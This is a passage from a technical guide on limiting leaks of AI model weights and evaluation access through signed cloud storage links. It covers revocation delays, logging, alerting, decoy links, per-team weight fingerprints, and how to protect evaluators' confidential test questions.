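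Many links stop working before their stated expiry time because the credentials used to sign them expire first. Programs in Amazon's cloud usually sign links with temporary credentials, which they get by taking on a role, a set of permissions that several people or programs can use in turn. A role session lasts one hour by default, and the credentials on a rented Amazon server typically last about six hours. In a comment on AWS's *Why does the presigned URL for my Amazon S3 bucket expire*, one customer reported requesting a link that would last a year and getting one that lasted about 12 hours.

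A developer can make a link last the full week by signing it with a permanent access key. That seems a poor choice for model weights, because a stolen permanent key works until somebody deactivates it. AWS advises customers to use only temporary credentials.

The developer can also set a lower maximum link age for a whole storage area. S3 then checks the signing date in each link and refuses any link older than that limit. AWS's sample rule uses 15 minutes. AWS advises against a limit below 60 seconds, because small delays and inaccurate clocks would block legitimate requests.

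This rule could also help after a leak. If the developer added a 15-minute limit to `lab-weights`, every link to that storage area more than 15 minutes old would fail, including any the developer had forgotten. The rule is weaker against a dishonest employee, who can write a future date into a link and give it to somebody to use on that date. That link will work only if the credentials behind it are still valid, and temporary credentials last at most 36 hours.

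### Revoking an S3 link through its signer

How a developer can cancel an S3 link depends on the credentials used to sign it. The developer can deactivate a permanent key, or remove the signer's permission to read the files. For temporary credentials, the developer can revoke the role's sessions.

AWS cannot withdraw temporary credentials after issuing them, but it checks their permissions at every request, so removing the permissions has the same effect, according to its *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. When an administrator chooses "Revoke active sessions" for a role, AWS adds a rule that denies access to everyone who assumed the role before that moment or within about 30 seconds afterwards. AWS says the extra 30 seconds allow time for the rule to spread through its systems. Its *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a policy change might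 take a few minutes to take effect.

People under pressure may do something else, such as shutting down the computer that made the link. This doesn't work, as de Jager (2023), in *Pre-signed at your Service*, showed with three tests:

| How the test link was signed | What the tester then deleted | How long the link kept working |
|---|---|---|
| With the role of a rented Amazon server | The server | 6 to 6.5 hours |
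| With a user's own credentials | The user | It stopped working |
| With a role that a user had taken on | The user | 1 hour |

In the first and third tests, the credentials outlived the server or user that had obtained them. A developer that deletes a departing contractor's account should therefore also revoke the sessions of any role the contractor used.

Revoking sessions can interrupt other work because the rule applies to everyone who uses the role, and de Jager found no easy way to list the active sessions and select one. Programs can take on the role again and continue, but a long job may fail in the meantime. The developer can avoid this by creating a role used only to sign links to the checkpoint.

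### Azure's keys, policies and delegated keys

Azure offers four ways to revoke a shared access signature. They differ in which links they cancel and how quickly they work.

| Method | Links it cancels | Delay that Microsoft gives |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate the account key | Every account SAS and service SAS signed with that key | No figure |
| Change or delete a stored access policy | Every service SAS that names the policy | Up to 30 seconds |
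| Revoke the user delegation key | Every user delegation SAS signed with that key | Some delay, no figure |
| Remove the issuer's role | Every user delegation SAS from that issuer that depends on the role | Some delay, no figure |

Regenerating the account key disrupts the most unrelated access. If the developer signed links for all three teams with one key, regenerating it to revoke Team B's leaked link would also cut off Teams A and C. Programs that use the key also fail until somebody gives them a new one. Microsoft's *Manage storage account access keys* explains that Azure provides two keys for each account so that an administrator can switch programs to the second before regenerating the first. That keeps the programs running, but links signed with the first key still stop working. Regenerating the account key does not revoke user delegation links.

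With a stored access policy, the developer keeps the start time, expiry and permissions on the server and puts only the policy's name in the link:

```
labstore.blob.core.windows.net/checkpoints/model-a/part-01.bin
  ?sr=c
  &si=team-b-october
  &sig=Qm7x...4c%3D
```

A link that names a stored policy, such as `team-b-october`, is a compromise between a signed link and a random string, because the server looks up the policy to find out what the link currently allows. The developer can shorten the expiry, remove a permission or delete the policy without touching the other teams' links.

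Microsoft's *Define a stored access policy* says that a change might take up to 30 seconds to take effect, but *Manage access with stored access policies* says links stop working immediately. A developer should plan for 30 seconds. Each container can have only five policies at a time, which is enough for three teams but not for 12 individual researchers. The developer must also attach the policy when creating the link, because they cannot add one after a leak.

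Stored policies work only with a service SAS. For a user delegation SAS, Microsoft says the quickest way to revoke access is to revoke the user delegation key. Azure caches both keys and role assignments, so old links may keep working for a while. *Create a User Delegation SAS using Azure CLI*, an exercise from the training company Cloud Guru, tells students they may have to wait up to five minutes, which is a useful guide for a test but not a promise from Microsoft.

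The best reason to choose a service SAS for model weights is that a developer can cancel some links without affecting others in about 30 seconds. However, the program that signs the links needs the account key. A developer can get much of the same benefit from a user delegation SAS by creating a separate issuer identity for each team and, after a leak, removing only the role of the team whose link leaked.

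### Links that come back to life

Some cancelled Azure links can start working again. According to *Delete and ReSAStore* (Sivakumaran, 2023), this happens if an administrator deletes a stored policy and later creates one with the same name, as long as the new policy allows access. A user delegation link that failed because its issuer lost a role also works again if the issuer regains it.

Sivakumaran's tests also showed that deleting a container or file did not permanently cancel the links to it. Unexpired links opened the contents of a new container or file created under the old name. Suppose the developer deletes the container `checkpoints` when a project ends in June, then creates another `checkpoints` for a new model in September. A former tester with an unexpired one-year link to the old container could download the new model. Deleting the whole storage account did cancel the links,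 because a new account has new keys.

Microsoft's security team decided this did not need a fix. Sivakumaran suggests signing a unique identifier for each container instead of its name. Until Azure does that, the developer can avoid the problem by never reusing a policy or container name.

A user delegation SAS lasts seven days at most, but an account SAS can last for decades, like the one Microsoft set to expire in 2051. Administrators can limit how long an old link stays dangerous by setting a maximum lifetime for a storage account's links. Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* describes two settings for links that exceed the limit, "Log" and "Block". Under "Log", the default, such a link still works, and Azure records the violation only if the administrator has turned on the relevant logging. A one-week limit would have stopped Microsoft's 30-year link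 only under "Block". "Block" does not apply to a service SAS with a stored policy, so somebody still has to check the dates in those policies.

### Copying takes minutes, detection can take years

A short expiry protects weights only if the link expires before a stranger uses it. The download time in seconds is the file size in gigabytes, multiplied by eight to convert bytes to bits, divided by the connection speed in gigabits per second. At 1 Gbit/s, the 400 GB checkpoint takes 3,200 seconds.

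| | 100 Mbit/s | 1 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 4 GB file | 5 min 20 s | 32 s | 3.2 s |
| All 400 GB | 8 h 53 min | 53 min | 5 min 20 s |
| Full copies in one hour | 0 | 1 | 11 |

These are ideal times, and real transfers are usually somewhat slower. At 1 Gbit/s, a stranger who finds one-hour links immediately has just enough time to download the one copy they need.

Making the links expire after ten minutes would not necessarily stop this. S3 checks the expiry only when a request begins, so the expiry time limits when someone can start a download but does little to limit how much they can take. A stranger with links to all 100 files could start 100 downloads in the ninth minute and let them run for the next 53 minutes.

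The same probably applies to revocation. Amazon checks permissions at each request, and Microsoft says a changed policy governs future requests. Neither company promises to cut off a transfer already under way. However, many download programs request a large file in pieces, and such a program would fail at the first piece it requested after the expiry or revocation took effect.

Developers often take much longer to notice a leak than a stranger takes to copy the files. Meta closed the LLaMA link about two hours after Presser published his script, and Microsoft's storage link stayed open for almost three years. The next table shows how many times someone could copy the checkpoint before a link stopped working.

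| How long the link stays open | Copies at 1 Gbit/s | Copies at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours, as in Meta's case | 2 | 22 |
| A weekend, from Friday at 17:00 to Monday at 09:00 | 72 | 720 |
| 7 days, the longest an S3 link can last | 189 | 1,890 |

An expiry time long enough for an emailed link won't reliably stop a stranger who gets the link straight away from using it. Expiry mainly protects against strangers who find copies later, in old logs, backups and published notebooks.

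The developer should therefore base the expiry on when the recipient will start the download. An emailed link may need to last a day, because the team's leader could be travelling or asleep. If the team can agree on a time, an hour may be enough. A link to an endpoint can reasonably last longer than one to weights, since closing the endpoint ends access. For a two-week test, a key that expires at the end of the fourteenth day would avoid interruptions, and nobody would have to remember to cancel it.

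### Access brokers and one-minute links

An access broker is a service that checks a person's identity and then issues a short-lived link. Hugging Face's gated downloads work this way. Similarly, when a signed-in user clicks the download button in Amazon's web console, the console creates a link that lasts five minutes.

For the 400 GB checkpoint, a broker could work as follows:

1. A researcher in Team B signs in, and her download program asks the broker for `part-00.bin`.
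2. The broker checks that she is still on Team B's list and that the team may have this file.
3. The broker signs a link that lasts one or two minutes.
4. The program starts the download immediately and asks for the next file when it finishes.

At 1 Gbit/s, each file takes 32 seconds, so a two-minute link leaves time to restart if the connection drops. On a slower connection, a download already in progress can continue after the link expires. If the download fails after that, the program requests a new link. The program needs 100 links to fetch the checkpoint, but it handles them without the researcher noticing.

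Someone who copies one of these links from a log gets at most 1 per cent of the checkpoint, and only by acting within two minutes. If the developer removes the researcher from the list, the broker refuses her next request. She can still use any link she already has until it expires, at most two minutes later. The developer gets almost the same control as with a random string, while the storage service still delivers the files.

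Amazon applies the same reasoning in S3 Object Lambda, which runs a small program to alter a file as somebody downloads it. The program can run for no more than 60 seconds, and AWS notes that the link it receives lasts 61 seconds.

Links that expire within minutes need accurate clocks. Microsoft's *Create shared access signatures* warns that clocks may differ by up to 15 minutes in either direction. If the broker's clock runs three minutes slow, a link meant to last two minutes will already have expired when the researcher gets it. On Azure, the developer should test short-lived links before relying on them, and extend the expiry time if legitimate downloads fail.

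A broker also has to check who is requesting the link. One customer who commented on AWS's help page had built a service that created a new S3 link each time somebody opened a longer-lived address. Another replied that this "totally invalidates the security of the url", perhaps missing that the address had its own signed expiry. But a service like this does not check identity, so the longer-lived address is itself a bearer link.

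A thief with the researcher's password or access token can still get links from a proper broker. The developer can make this harder by requiring a second proof of identity at sign-in and by limiting how many files each person can request in a day.

### Why single-use links fail

A single-use link stops working after the download, so a copy left in an inbox is then useless. Like Meta's limit of five downloads, it requires a server that keeps count, and the developer has to decide what counts as a download.

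If the server counts every request to a single-use link, a dropped connection uses up the link. Suppose a team downloads 100 files from a developer, each through its own link, and each download has an independent 2 per cent chance of failing partway. The chance that all 100 succeed at the first attempt is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, so the team would probably have to ask the developer for at least one new link. If the server allowed three attempts per file, the chance of getting all 100 would be more than 99.9 per cent.

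Parallel downloads cause a similar problem. A program that fetches a 4 GB file in 100 MB pieces sends 40 requests, so a limit of five requests would stop it after 500 MB. Counting only finished downloads would let somebody fetch almost the whole file, stop before the end and start again. It is fairer to limit the total bytes sent. A 6 GB limit on a 4 GB file would leave 2 GB for a failed attempt, which is too little for a second full copy.

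Email scanners and chat previews can use up a link before its recipient sees it. Counting a use only when the download button is pressed keeps most previews from using up the link, but not scanners that press buttons. Requiring a login before the download would stop those scanners, but the link would no longer be a pure bearer link.

If the server checks whether a link is unused and marks it as used in separate steps, two requests that arrive at the same moment may both pass the check before the server marks the link. The server has to check and mark the link in one step that no other request can interrupt.

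Even a perfect single-use link lets a thief download the file if the thief uses it before the intended recipient. The recipient then sees an error and may report it, so the limit is a useful way to detect theft if the error message asks the recipient to contact the developer. But if links often fail for innocent reasons, recipients will ask for another without suspecting theft.

As a simpler compromise, a broker can count the links it has issued to each person for each file, allow three, and alert the developer when someone asks for a fourth.

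### Separate links, separate revocation

Giving each team its own link helps the developer avoid a collective cut-off like the one OpenAI imposed on its Sora testers. Separate links are enough if they are random strings, but not if they are signed with the same key. If the developer signs 100 links for each of the three teams with one key, deactivating that key to cancel Team B's links would cancel all 300.

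Each team therefore needs its own signer or policy as well as its own links. On S3, the developer can create the roles `share-team-a`, `share-team-b` and `share-team-c`, and revoke one role's sessions. On Azure, the developer can use a separate stored policy or issuer identity for each team. An account SAS is a bad choice because the developer can cancel it only by regenerating the key.

Separation by person is better still, because the other members of Team B can keep their access when one researcher leaves. Twelve researchers would need 12 roles or policies, and somebody has to create and eventually delete each one. So at about this size, a broker with a list of names becomes easier.

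### A revocation drill

A developer should practise revoking a link before it sends out any real ones. For files, it can put a 4 GB dummy file in the same storage as the real files, make a link to it in the usual way, and pretend that a stranger has the link. A tiny file would download too quickly to show what happens to a transfer in progress.

1. **Stop new links.** Suspend the team's access to the broker or signing program, so that nobody can replace the cancelled link.
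2. **Cancel the old link.** Delete the team's policy, revoke its role's sessions or use whichever other method fits. If nobody knows who signed the link, move the file.
3. **Cancel derived keys.** An intruder who broke into the signing program may have taken a key that can sign more links. On S3, deactivate the access key from which the program derived it. On Azure, revoke the user delegation key itself. Signing the issuer out is not enough, because the delegation key works independently of that login for up to seven days.
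4. **Clear the caches.** Some developers use a content delivery network, a group of servers that keep copies of files close to the people who download them. These servers may go on sending a file without asking the original storage, so the developer must delete their copies too.
5. **Check running downloads.** Start one before the drill and see whether it finishes. If the developer runs the download server, it can close the connection. With S3 or Azure, it should expect the transfer to continue.
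6. **Test from outside.** Open the link every 30 seconds from a computer outside the company until it fails, and write down how long that took. Then check that the other teams' links still work.
7. **Issue a replacement.** Use a new name for the policy, so that the old link does not come back to life.

For an endpoint, the developer can run the drill with a spare key. The file steps still apply in outline, but other things can outlast the key:

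1. **Disable the key** and send a question with it. The server should return an error.
2. **End active sessions.** Some servers check the key only when a connection opens, so an agent that is already connected may keep working. A tester who signed in through a website may also have a browser cookie that remains valid after the key stops.
3. **Cancel queued jobs.** If a tester submitted ten thousand questions to run overnight, the server may still answer them, and may save the results at a separate link.
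4. **Find other credentials** that the tester's account created, such as a second key or a temporary token, and cancel those.
5. **Clear the key cache.** To save time, the server that receives requests may remember for several minutes that a key is valid.
6. **Test from outside,** then give the real tester a new key.

The developer also needs to know who has permission to revoke access outside working hours. A revocation that takes 30 seconds is of little use if the only person who can start it is asleep. For example, AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* states that an administrator needs a particular permission to revoke a role's sessions. The revocation drill should include whoever is on call.

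### Once someone has a copy

Suppose Team B's folder link leaks and a stranger starts copying the checkpoint at 1 Gbit/s, one file after another. The developer takes half an hour to respond, and the revocation takes effect 30 seconds later. By then the stranger has 57 complete files, or 228 GB, and may get one more if the current transfer continues. This is probably the best realistic outcome, because the stranger cannot run the model without the missing files. If the developer had taken an hour, the stranger would have copied all 100 files.

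Revoking a link has no effect on weight files that a stranger has already downloaded, because running them does not ordinarily require contact with the developer's server. Encrypting the files and sending the key separately would prevent anyone without the key from using them, but an authorised recipient has to decrypt the weights to use them and can then copy the decrypted version.

The developer should still cancel the link, even if somebody definitely has a full copy. Other people may have the link but not have used it yet. A folder link could also expose later versions of the model.

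## Can logs show who used a link?

After cancelling a leaked link, a developer can use the storage service's log to find out when the link was used and from which network address. The log cannot identify the person who used it, because the link works without users identifying themselves. The entry for a signed link usually includes an account, but that account belongs to whoever signed the link.

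### One log entry, field by field

Suppose the developer signed Team B's 100 links at 18:00 on 8 October, using the role `share-team-b`. Here is an invented entry for one download, shortened, with field names from AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs*:

```
request_time         2026-10-08T21:14:07Z
remote_ip            203.0.113.45
requester            assumed-role/share-team-b/release-bot
operation            REST.GET.OBJECT
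key_name             model-a/part-37.bin
request_uri          GET /model-a/part-37.bin?x-link=b-0417&X-Amz-Expires=86400&...
http_status          200
bytes_sent_size      4000000000
object_size          4000000000
total_duration       32150
user_agent           Wget/1.21.4
authentication_type  QueryString
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `request_time` | Amazon received the request at 21:14:07, universal time |
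| `remote_ip` | The network address from which the request appeared to come |
| `requester` | The role and program that signed the link |
| `operation` and `key_name` | Somebody read `part-37.bin` |
| `request_uri` | The requested address, with the link's lifetime and an identifier, `b-0417`, that the developer added |
| `http_status` | 200 means that the request succeeded |
| `bytes_sent_size` and `object_size` | Amazon sent 4 GB of a 4 GB file |
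| `total_duration` | The request took 32,150 milliseconds, or about 32 seconds |
| `user_agent` | The name of the downloading program, here a common command-line tool |
| `authentication_type` | The credentials were in the address, as they are in a presigned URL |

An investigator can easily mistake the name in the `requester` field for that of the person who downloaded the file. The field sometimes includes a person's name, and in an example on AWS's security blog it ends in `bob@example.com`. If Bob signed a link and emailed it to Team B, every download through that link would appear under his name, including downloads by other people.

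The network address is better evidence about the user, though it identifies a connection, not a person. According to AWS's *Identifying presigned requests*, the log contains the last address the traffic had before it reached Amazon. A whole university may share one address, and a stranger can hide their own by connecting through a rented server. The program's name is even weaker evidence, because the user's software supplies it and can give a false one.

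### Issuance records and use records

The log entry is a use record. To interpret it, the developer also needs an issuance record, made when it created the link:

```
link id     b-0417
sent to     Team B's leader, by email
signed by   release-bot, with the role share-team-b
opens       model-a/part-00.bin to part-99.bin, read only
valid       8 October 18:00 to 9 October 18:00
```

The identifier `b-0417` joins the two records. AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format* explains that S3 ignores any parameter whose name begins with `x-` but still writes it to the log. The developer's program can therefore add `x-link=b-0417` to all 100 addresses before signing them. Removing or changing the identifier after that invalidates the signature.

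AWS's *Using presigned URLs to identify per-requester usage of Amazon S3* describes a similar method for billing. A company includes each customer's name in the signed part of that customer's links, then adds up the bytes sent under each name. For model weights, a meaningless code is better than a name, since a stranger who finds the link can read any name in it.

On Azure, the developer can use a link's signature as the identifier. Microsoft Azure's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* explains that the log contains a SHA-256 hash of each link's signature. The developer can compute the same hash when it issues the link and store it beside the recipient's name. Azed, Dreymann and Shiva P (2025) point out in *Cloud forensics* that the hash stays the same wherever somebody uses the link. An investigator can therefore follow one link across networks.

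The joined records show that someone used the link sent to Team B's leader, but not whether that person was the leader. Giving each researcher a separate link narrows down who it could have been.

### Links that leave no issuance record

The cloud companies do not create the issuance record for the developer. Wiz explains that when an employee creates an account SAS in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and signs the link, which is only a piece of text, on the employee's computer. Azure receives a request for the key but no request to create a link.

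The same is true of S3. de Jager created presigned URLs with Amazon's logging switched on and found events for their use but not their creation. A user delegation SAS leaves slightly more evidence, because the storage log records who requested the delegation key, as Azed and colleagues show. But one key can sign many links, so an investigator can't tell from that entry how many were created.

The developer should therefore make its sharing program write the issuance record before it releases a link. Links that an employee signs without the program won't have this record, but the developer can find them by searching the use records for presigned requests with a missing or unknown identifier. On S3, presigned requests have `QueryString` as the authentication type and `X-Amz-Expires` in the address. The search can't find a link that an employee has signed but nobody has used yet.

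### Logs to switch on before sharing

Records of downloads may also be missing, because neither Amazon nor Azure logs individual downloads by default. If a developer turns on logging only after discovering a leak, the logs will not cover earlier downloads.

Amazon offers two logs. One is the server access log, from which the example entry comes. The other is CloudTrail, a general record of actions in a customer's account, which includes downloads only if the customer turns on "data events". AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* compares them:

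| | Server access log | CloudTrail data events |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Within a few hours | Every 5 minutes |
| Total size of the requested file | Yes | No |
| Requests with invalid credentials | Yes | No |
| A way to check whether someone altered the log | No | Yes |
| Can cover one folder only | No | Yes |
| Cost | Storage only, if delivered to an S3 bucket | A fee for events, plus storage |

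For a checkpoint, it makes sense to use both CloudTrail and the server access log. CloudTrail events arrive soon enough for alerts, and the developer can limit the cost by recording only those for `model-a`. The server access log is better for working out afterwards how much of each file somebody downloaded.

The server access log may be incomplete. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that a record may arrive late, twice or not at all, and that the log may miss some requests in the first hour after a customer turns it on. An investigator can use request numbers to remove duplicates, but cannot treat a missing entry as proof that nobody downloaded a file. Billing reports can include requests that the log missed, so they provide a rough check.

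On Azure, the developer has to turn on storage logs separately for each account. Without logs, the developer can still check Azure's metrics, which Wiz says keep totals for up to 93 days by default. The metrics can show that somebody used SAS links with an account, but not which link or from where.

The logs also need protection. One of de Jager's sample entries contains a link's full signature in the referring-page field, so anyone who can read a recent log may find a working link in it.

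### What an investigator can find out

After a leak, most of the urgent questions correspond to particular fields.

| Question | Amazon | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Which link did they use? | `x-link` in `request_uri` | `AuthenticationHash` |
| Which files did they open? | `key_name` | `ObjectKey` |
| How many bytes did they get? | `bytes_sent_size` | `ResponseBodySize` |
| Which addresses did they use? | `remote_ip` | `CallerIpAddress` |
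| Did they copy whole files? | `bytes_sent_size` against `object_size` | `ResponseBodySize` against the file's known size |
| Did they change anything? | `operation`, for entries such as `REST.PUT.OBJECT` | `OperationName`, for entries such as `PutBlob`, `PutBlock`, `CopyBlob` and `DeleteBlob` |

To check whether someone downloaded a whole file, the investigator has to add up the bytes sent for that file. A program that fetches the 4 GB file `part-37.bin` in 40 pieces of 100 MB creates 40 log entries, none of which looks like a complete copy. A total of 4 GB could still mean that somebody fetched the first half twice, because the access log doesn't record which part of the file each request covered. The developer should assume that the copy is complete.

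Suppose the developer groups all the entries for `b-0417` by address and gets this result:

| Address | Files | Data sent | Time on 8 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198.51.100.20 | 100 | 400 GB | 19:02 to 19:56 |
| 203.0.113.45 | 57 | 228 GB | 20:54 to 21:25 |

The first address belongs to Team B's university and the second to a company that rents out servers. A stranger may have copied more than half of the checkpoint, or a team member may have started a second download on a rented machine and stopped it after realising that the first had worked. The log looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to phone the team.

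Refused requests can mislead too. When somebody opens a presigned URL in a browser, the browser may also request the site's icon, `favicon.ico`. The link does not cover that file, so S3 refuses the request and logs "AccessDenied". An investigator who stops reading there could miss the successful download on the next line.

### Alert rules for the 400 GB checkpoint

Team B needs about 400 GB, once, from a network that it can name in advance. That makes unusual use fairly easy to define.

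| Alert when | What it may mean | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One link identifier passes 440 GB | Somebody has started a second full download | Many failed transfers |
| A request comes from a network that the team did not name | The link has reached a stranger | A researcher working from home |
| Two networks use one identifier within an hour | Two people have the link | A laptop and a university cluster |
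| A write or deletion succeeds | The link allows too much, or someone has stolen a key | An engineer updating the files |
| A presigned request has no known identifier | Somebody signed a link outside the sharing program | An employee using Amazon's web console |
| One address gets 20 refusals in ten minutes | Somebody is trying other file names | A program retrying expired links |

The new-network rule is the most valuable because it can trigger an alert at the first file. The volume rule works only after the team has finished downloading. By the time the total passes 440 GB, a stranger may already have 40 GB. If the stranger downloads first, the alert will go off during the team's download.

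How quickly logs arrive matters at least as much as the choice of rule. At 1 Gbit/s, a stranger can copy 37.5 GB, or nine complete files, in the five minutes before CloudTrail delivers its next batch. At 10 Gbit/s, they can copy 375 GB, or 93 of the 100 files. The server access log takes hours to arrive, so an alert that depends on it will usually come after the stranger has copied every file.

Amazon also sells GuardDuty, which AWS says looks for unusual users, locations and requests in CloudTrail's data events. It probably protects a company's everyday storage better than a link that one team uses for one evening, because such a link has little normal behaviour for comparison.

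### Decoy links

A decoy link is one that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. The developer could put a link to a worthless 4 GB file called `model-b-full.bin` in the shared folder's notes, tell the team to ignore it, and set an alert for any request. An intruder in the team's mailbox or notebook doesn't know which links are real, so they may open the decoy. A fake API key can serve as a decoy for an endpoint.

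Like any other log entry, a request to a decoy link gives the developer a time and an address but no name. The advantage of a decoy is that it should get few innocent requests, although an email scanner can open it as easily as a real link. If each team has a different decoy, the alert also indicates where the stranger found it. There seems to be no published account of an AI developer using decoys to protect weights, so their value here is a reasonable guess based on how they work.

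### A different mark in each team's weights

None of these methods can identify the source of a model that turns up on a public website months later. To trace it, the developer has to give each team a copy with a different watermark, or fingerprint, embedded in the weights.

Some marks are small changes to the numbers themselves, and the developer needs the leaked file to read them. Others are secret questions with unusual answers, which the developer can test even if the leaker only offers the model through a website. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, describe a method of the second kind:

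1. A language model writes an ordinary-looking question, so that a leaker can't recognise it and block it.
2. The developer's model ranks the word fragments with which it might begin its answer. The method passes over the likeliest ones, which together have 80 per cent of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. The answer is then sensible but uncommon.
3. The developer trains the copy to give that answer, while keeping its other behaviour close to the original.

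For example, most models might answer a question about herbs for roast parsnips with "thyme", while Team B's copy answers "lovage". One odd answer proves little, so the developer asks many questions. Because the method picked each answer at random from three, an unrelated model should match no more than a third of them on average. If the developer asks *M* questions and blames a team when more than *m* answers match, the chance of wrongly blaming it is limited by:

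```
chance of a false match ≤ exp( −(2/M) × (m − M/3)² )
```

With 100 questions and a threshold of 60, this probability is about 1 in 1.5 million. Further training could therefore erase more than a third of the marks without making the evidence unusable.

Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 of these fingerprints into a model with 8 billion parameters without noticeably reducing its performance. A developer needs spares because once they use a question to accuse someone, other people running leaked copies can block it.

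A match would show that the model came from Team B's copy, but not who released it.

### Do the marks survive?

People who take a model often change it for innocent reasons, and those changes can damage a mark. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists the changes usually used to test whether a mark survives: further training (fine-tuning), storing the weights less precisely (quantisation), removing less important weights (pruning), and merging the model with another.

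Whether a mark survives fine-tuning depends heavily on the method. Nasery and colleagues' fingerprints persisted after training on a standard set of instructions. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most of its marked models kept their marks through training on two datasets, one of them medical. But *KinGuard* (2026), which tests its own method against older ones, found that fine-tuning completely erased Chain&Hash, an earlier type of mark. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) judge that a watermark in the weights of a model's layers needs few resources and is reasonably robust.

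Quantisation, which stores each number in fewer bits, seems to do less harm. *FPEdit* (2025) reports almost perfect recognition at both 8 and 4 bits, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* reports that its marks survived. Merging does more harm to weak marks. In *KinGuard*'s tests on a model with 7 billion parameters, its marks remained almost fully readable, while those of two older methods soon disappeared.

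Collusion is a greater threat to tracing, because the teams' copies differ only in their marks. If Teams A and B average the weights of their copies, each team's mark becomes half as strong, and the resulting copy may not be traceable to either team. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calls this a widespread weakness of current methods for image models and proposes a defence that worked in its own tests.

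The developer could resist averaging by giving groups of teams some marks in common. It could put one mark in the copies of A and B, another in those of A and C, and a third in those of B and C. If A and B average their copies, the mark they share keeps its full strength and the other two weaken, which points to A and B. With twelve recipients, covering every pair takes 66 marks and covering every group of two or more takes 4,083, but a model can hold thousands.

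*BlackCATT* (2026) studies a related problem in federated learning, where many participants train one model together and each receives a copy. It proposes a method designed to catch participants who collude, because putting a different mark in each copy was not enough. It adds that colluders can't reliably estimate their chance of being caught, which may deter them even if the tracing sometimes fails. In the same field, *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) still described finding the source of a leak as an open challenge for marks that are checked with secret questions.

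Most of these encouraging results come from researchers testing their own methods against ordinary changes. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) acted as a hostile operator and completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the models useful. A mark is therefore likely to identify a careless leaker, such as the customer's employee who released Miqu, but much less likely to identify someone who expects it and prepares to evade it.

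Marks also have practical drawbacks. Separate copies for three teams take up 1.2 TB instead of 400 GB, and each team needs its own list of file hashes. If the mark is in only one of the 100 files, the developer can store the other 99 once and keep three versions of the marked file, for a total of 408 GB. But two teams could then identify the marked file immediately by comparing hashes.

### Endpoint logs and confidential test questions

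A developer can log much more at an evaluation endpoint than at a file store, including every question and answer, and has good reason to. If intruders use a contractor's credentials to reach the wrong model, as reportedly happened with Claude Mythos Preview, only the logged text would show what they asked it to do.

External evaluators have good reasons to object to a developer seeing their test questions. The developer can train its next model to answer them, either deliberately or by accidentally including the logs in its training data. The model then scores well without being safer. The questions also reveal what the evaluators are looking for, and some may contain dangerous technical details. Brundage and colleagues write that auditors should be able to choose their own measures, and that audit criteria need protection against gaming.

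They also note that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. So it is hard to tell how often developers and evaluators adopt any particular compromise. There are three obvious ones.

**Metadata-only logs** record the circumstances of each request without its text:

```
time            2026-10-14T02:10:33Z
request id      7f31c9
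key             eval-team-b
address         203.0.113.45
model           heron-4-preview
question        412 word fragments
answer          1,930 word fragments
safety filter   off
```

With these records, the developer can notice a new network, a sudden rise in use or a request for the wrong model, but can't tell what an intruder asked. The developer probably wouldn't notice an intruder who sent 50 questions a day from the team's own network while the team sent thousands.

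**Short retention** means the developer logs the full text but deletes it after, say, seven days. The log is useful only if somebody notices a problem within the week. The Mythos group reportedly had access for two weeks before the story became public, by which time a seven-day log would have lost the first week's records. Deletion also doesn't help an evaluator if somebody copied their questions on the first day.

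**Third-party custody** means that an outside body keeps the text and releases it only in agreed circumstances, such as a suspected intrusion. In principle, this best meets the needs of both sides, but it requires funding and a custodian they both trust. The model still has to process each question on the developer's computers, so the evaluator must rely on the developer's promise not to keep another copy, unless technical controls prevent the developer from inspecting those computers.

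For a two-week test, metadata-only logs are probably the best default, provided that the evaluators keep their own record. The server can return a number with each answer, such as `7f31c9` above, and the evaluators' program can save it. If the developer suspects a leak, the evaluators send the developer their list of numbers without the questions. Any request in the developer's log that isn't on the list came from somebody else or from a team member working outside the program. The evaluators can find out which by asking the four people on the team.

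## Can a link be tied to its intended holder?

A developer can make a leaked link useless to most strangers by having the server require something besides the link. The options, from weakest to strongest, are a passcode, a request from a known network, a login, and a signature that only the holder's computer can make.

### A passcode

If the developer emails Team B's leader a link and then reads her a passcode over the phone, anyone who finds the link in a mail backup or a proxy log reaches only a passcode prompt. This protection is lost if the leader pastes both the link and the passcode into the team's chat.

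The server has to limit guesses, or a short passcode can be guessed, as were the short secrets in the text-message links that Danish and colleagues studied. A six-digit passcode has a million possible values, and a program making 1,000 guesses a second would try them all in under 17 minutes. If the page locks after five wrong guesses, a stranger has a 1 in 200,000 chance of guessing the passcode. However, anyone with the link can then lock the team out by entering five wrong passcodes.

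Amazon's and Microsoft's signed links have no field for a passcode. To require one, the developer would have to build a page that checks the passcode before giving out signed links. Those links would still be bearer links, so they should expire quickly.

### Known networks

S3 can refuse a presigned URL that somebody opens from the wrong network. According to AWS, a customer can attach this rule to the storage area, to the signer or to both. A rule on the storage area affects everyone who uses it, including the developer's own staff. A rule on the signer affects only that signer's requests and links, so the role `share-team-b` can have its own:

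```
role    share-team-b
deny    every request from outside 198.51.100.0/24
```

The last line permits the 256 addresses that begin with 198.51.100, which in this example belong to Team B's university. S3 would then have refused requests from the rented server that copied 57 files in the example log. Azure lets the issuer write the permitted addresses into the link itself.

Every student at the university passes this check, and so does an intruder who controls a computer there. A researcher at home has to route the download through the university's virtual private network (VPN), which may be slow for 400 GB.

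Some companies allow access to their storage only from their own networks but exempt outside partners. AWS's *Additional guardrails* recommends blocking presigned requests under such exemptions unless a partner specifically needs them, because a link signed under the exemption could otherwise work from anywhere. Adding Team B's addresses to the permitted list is safer than exempting the team.

### A login after the link

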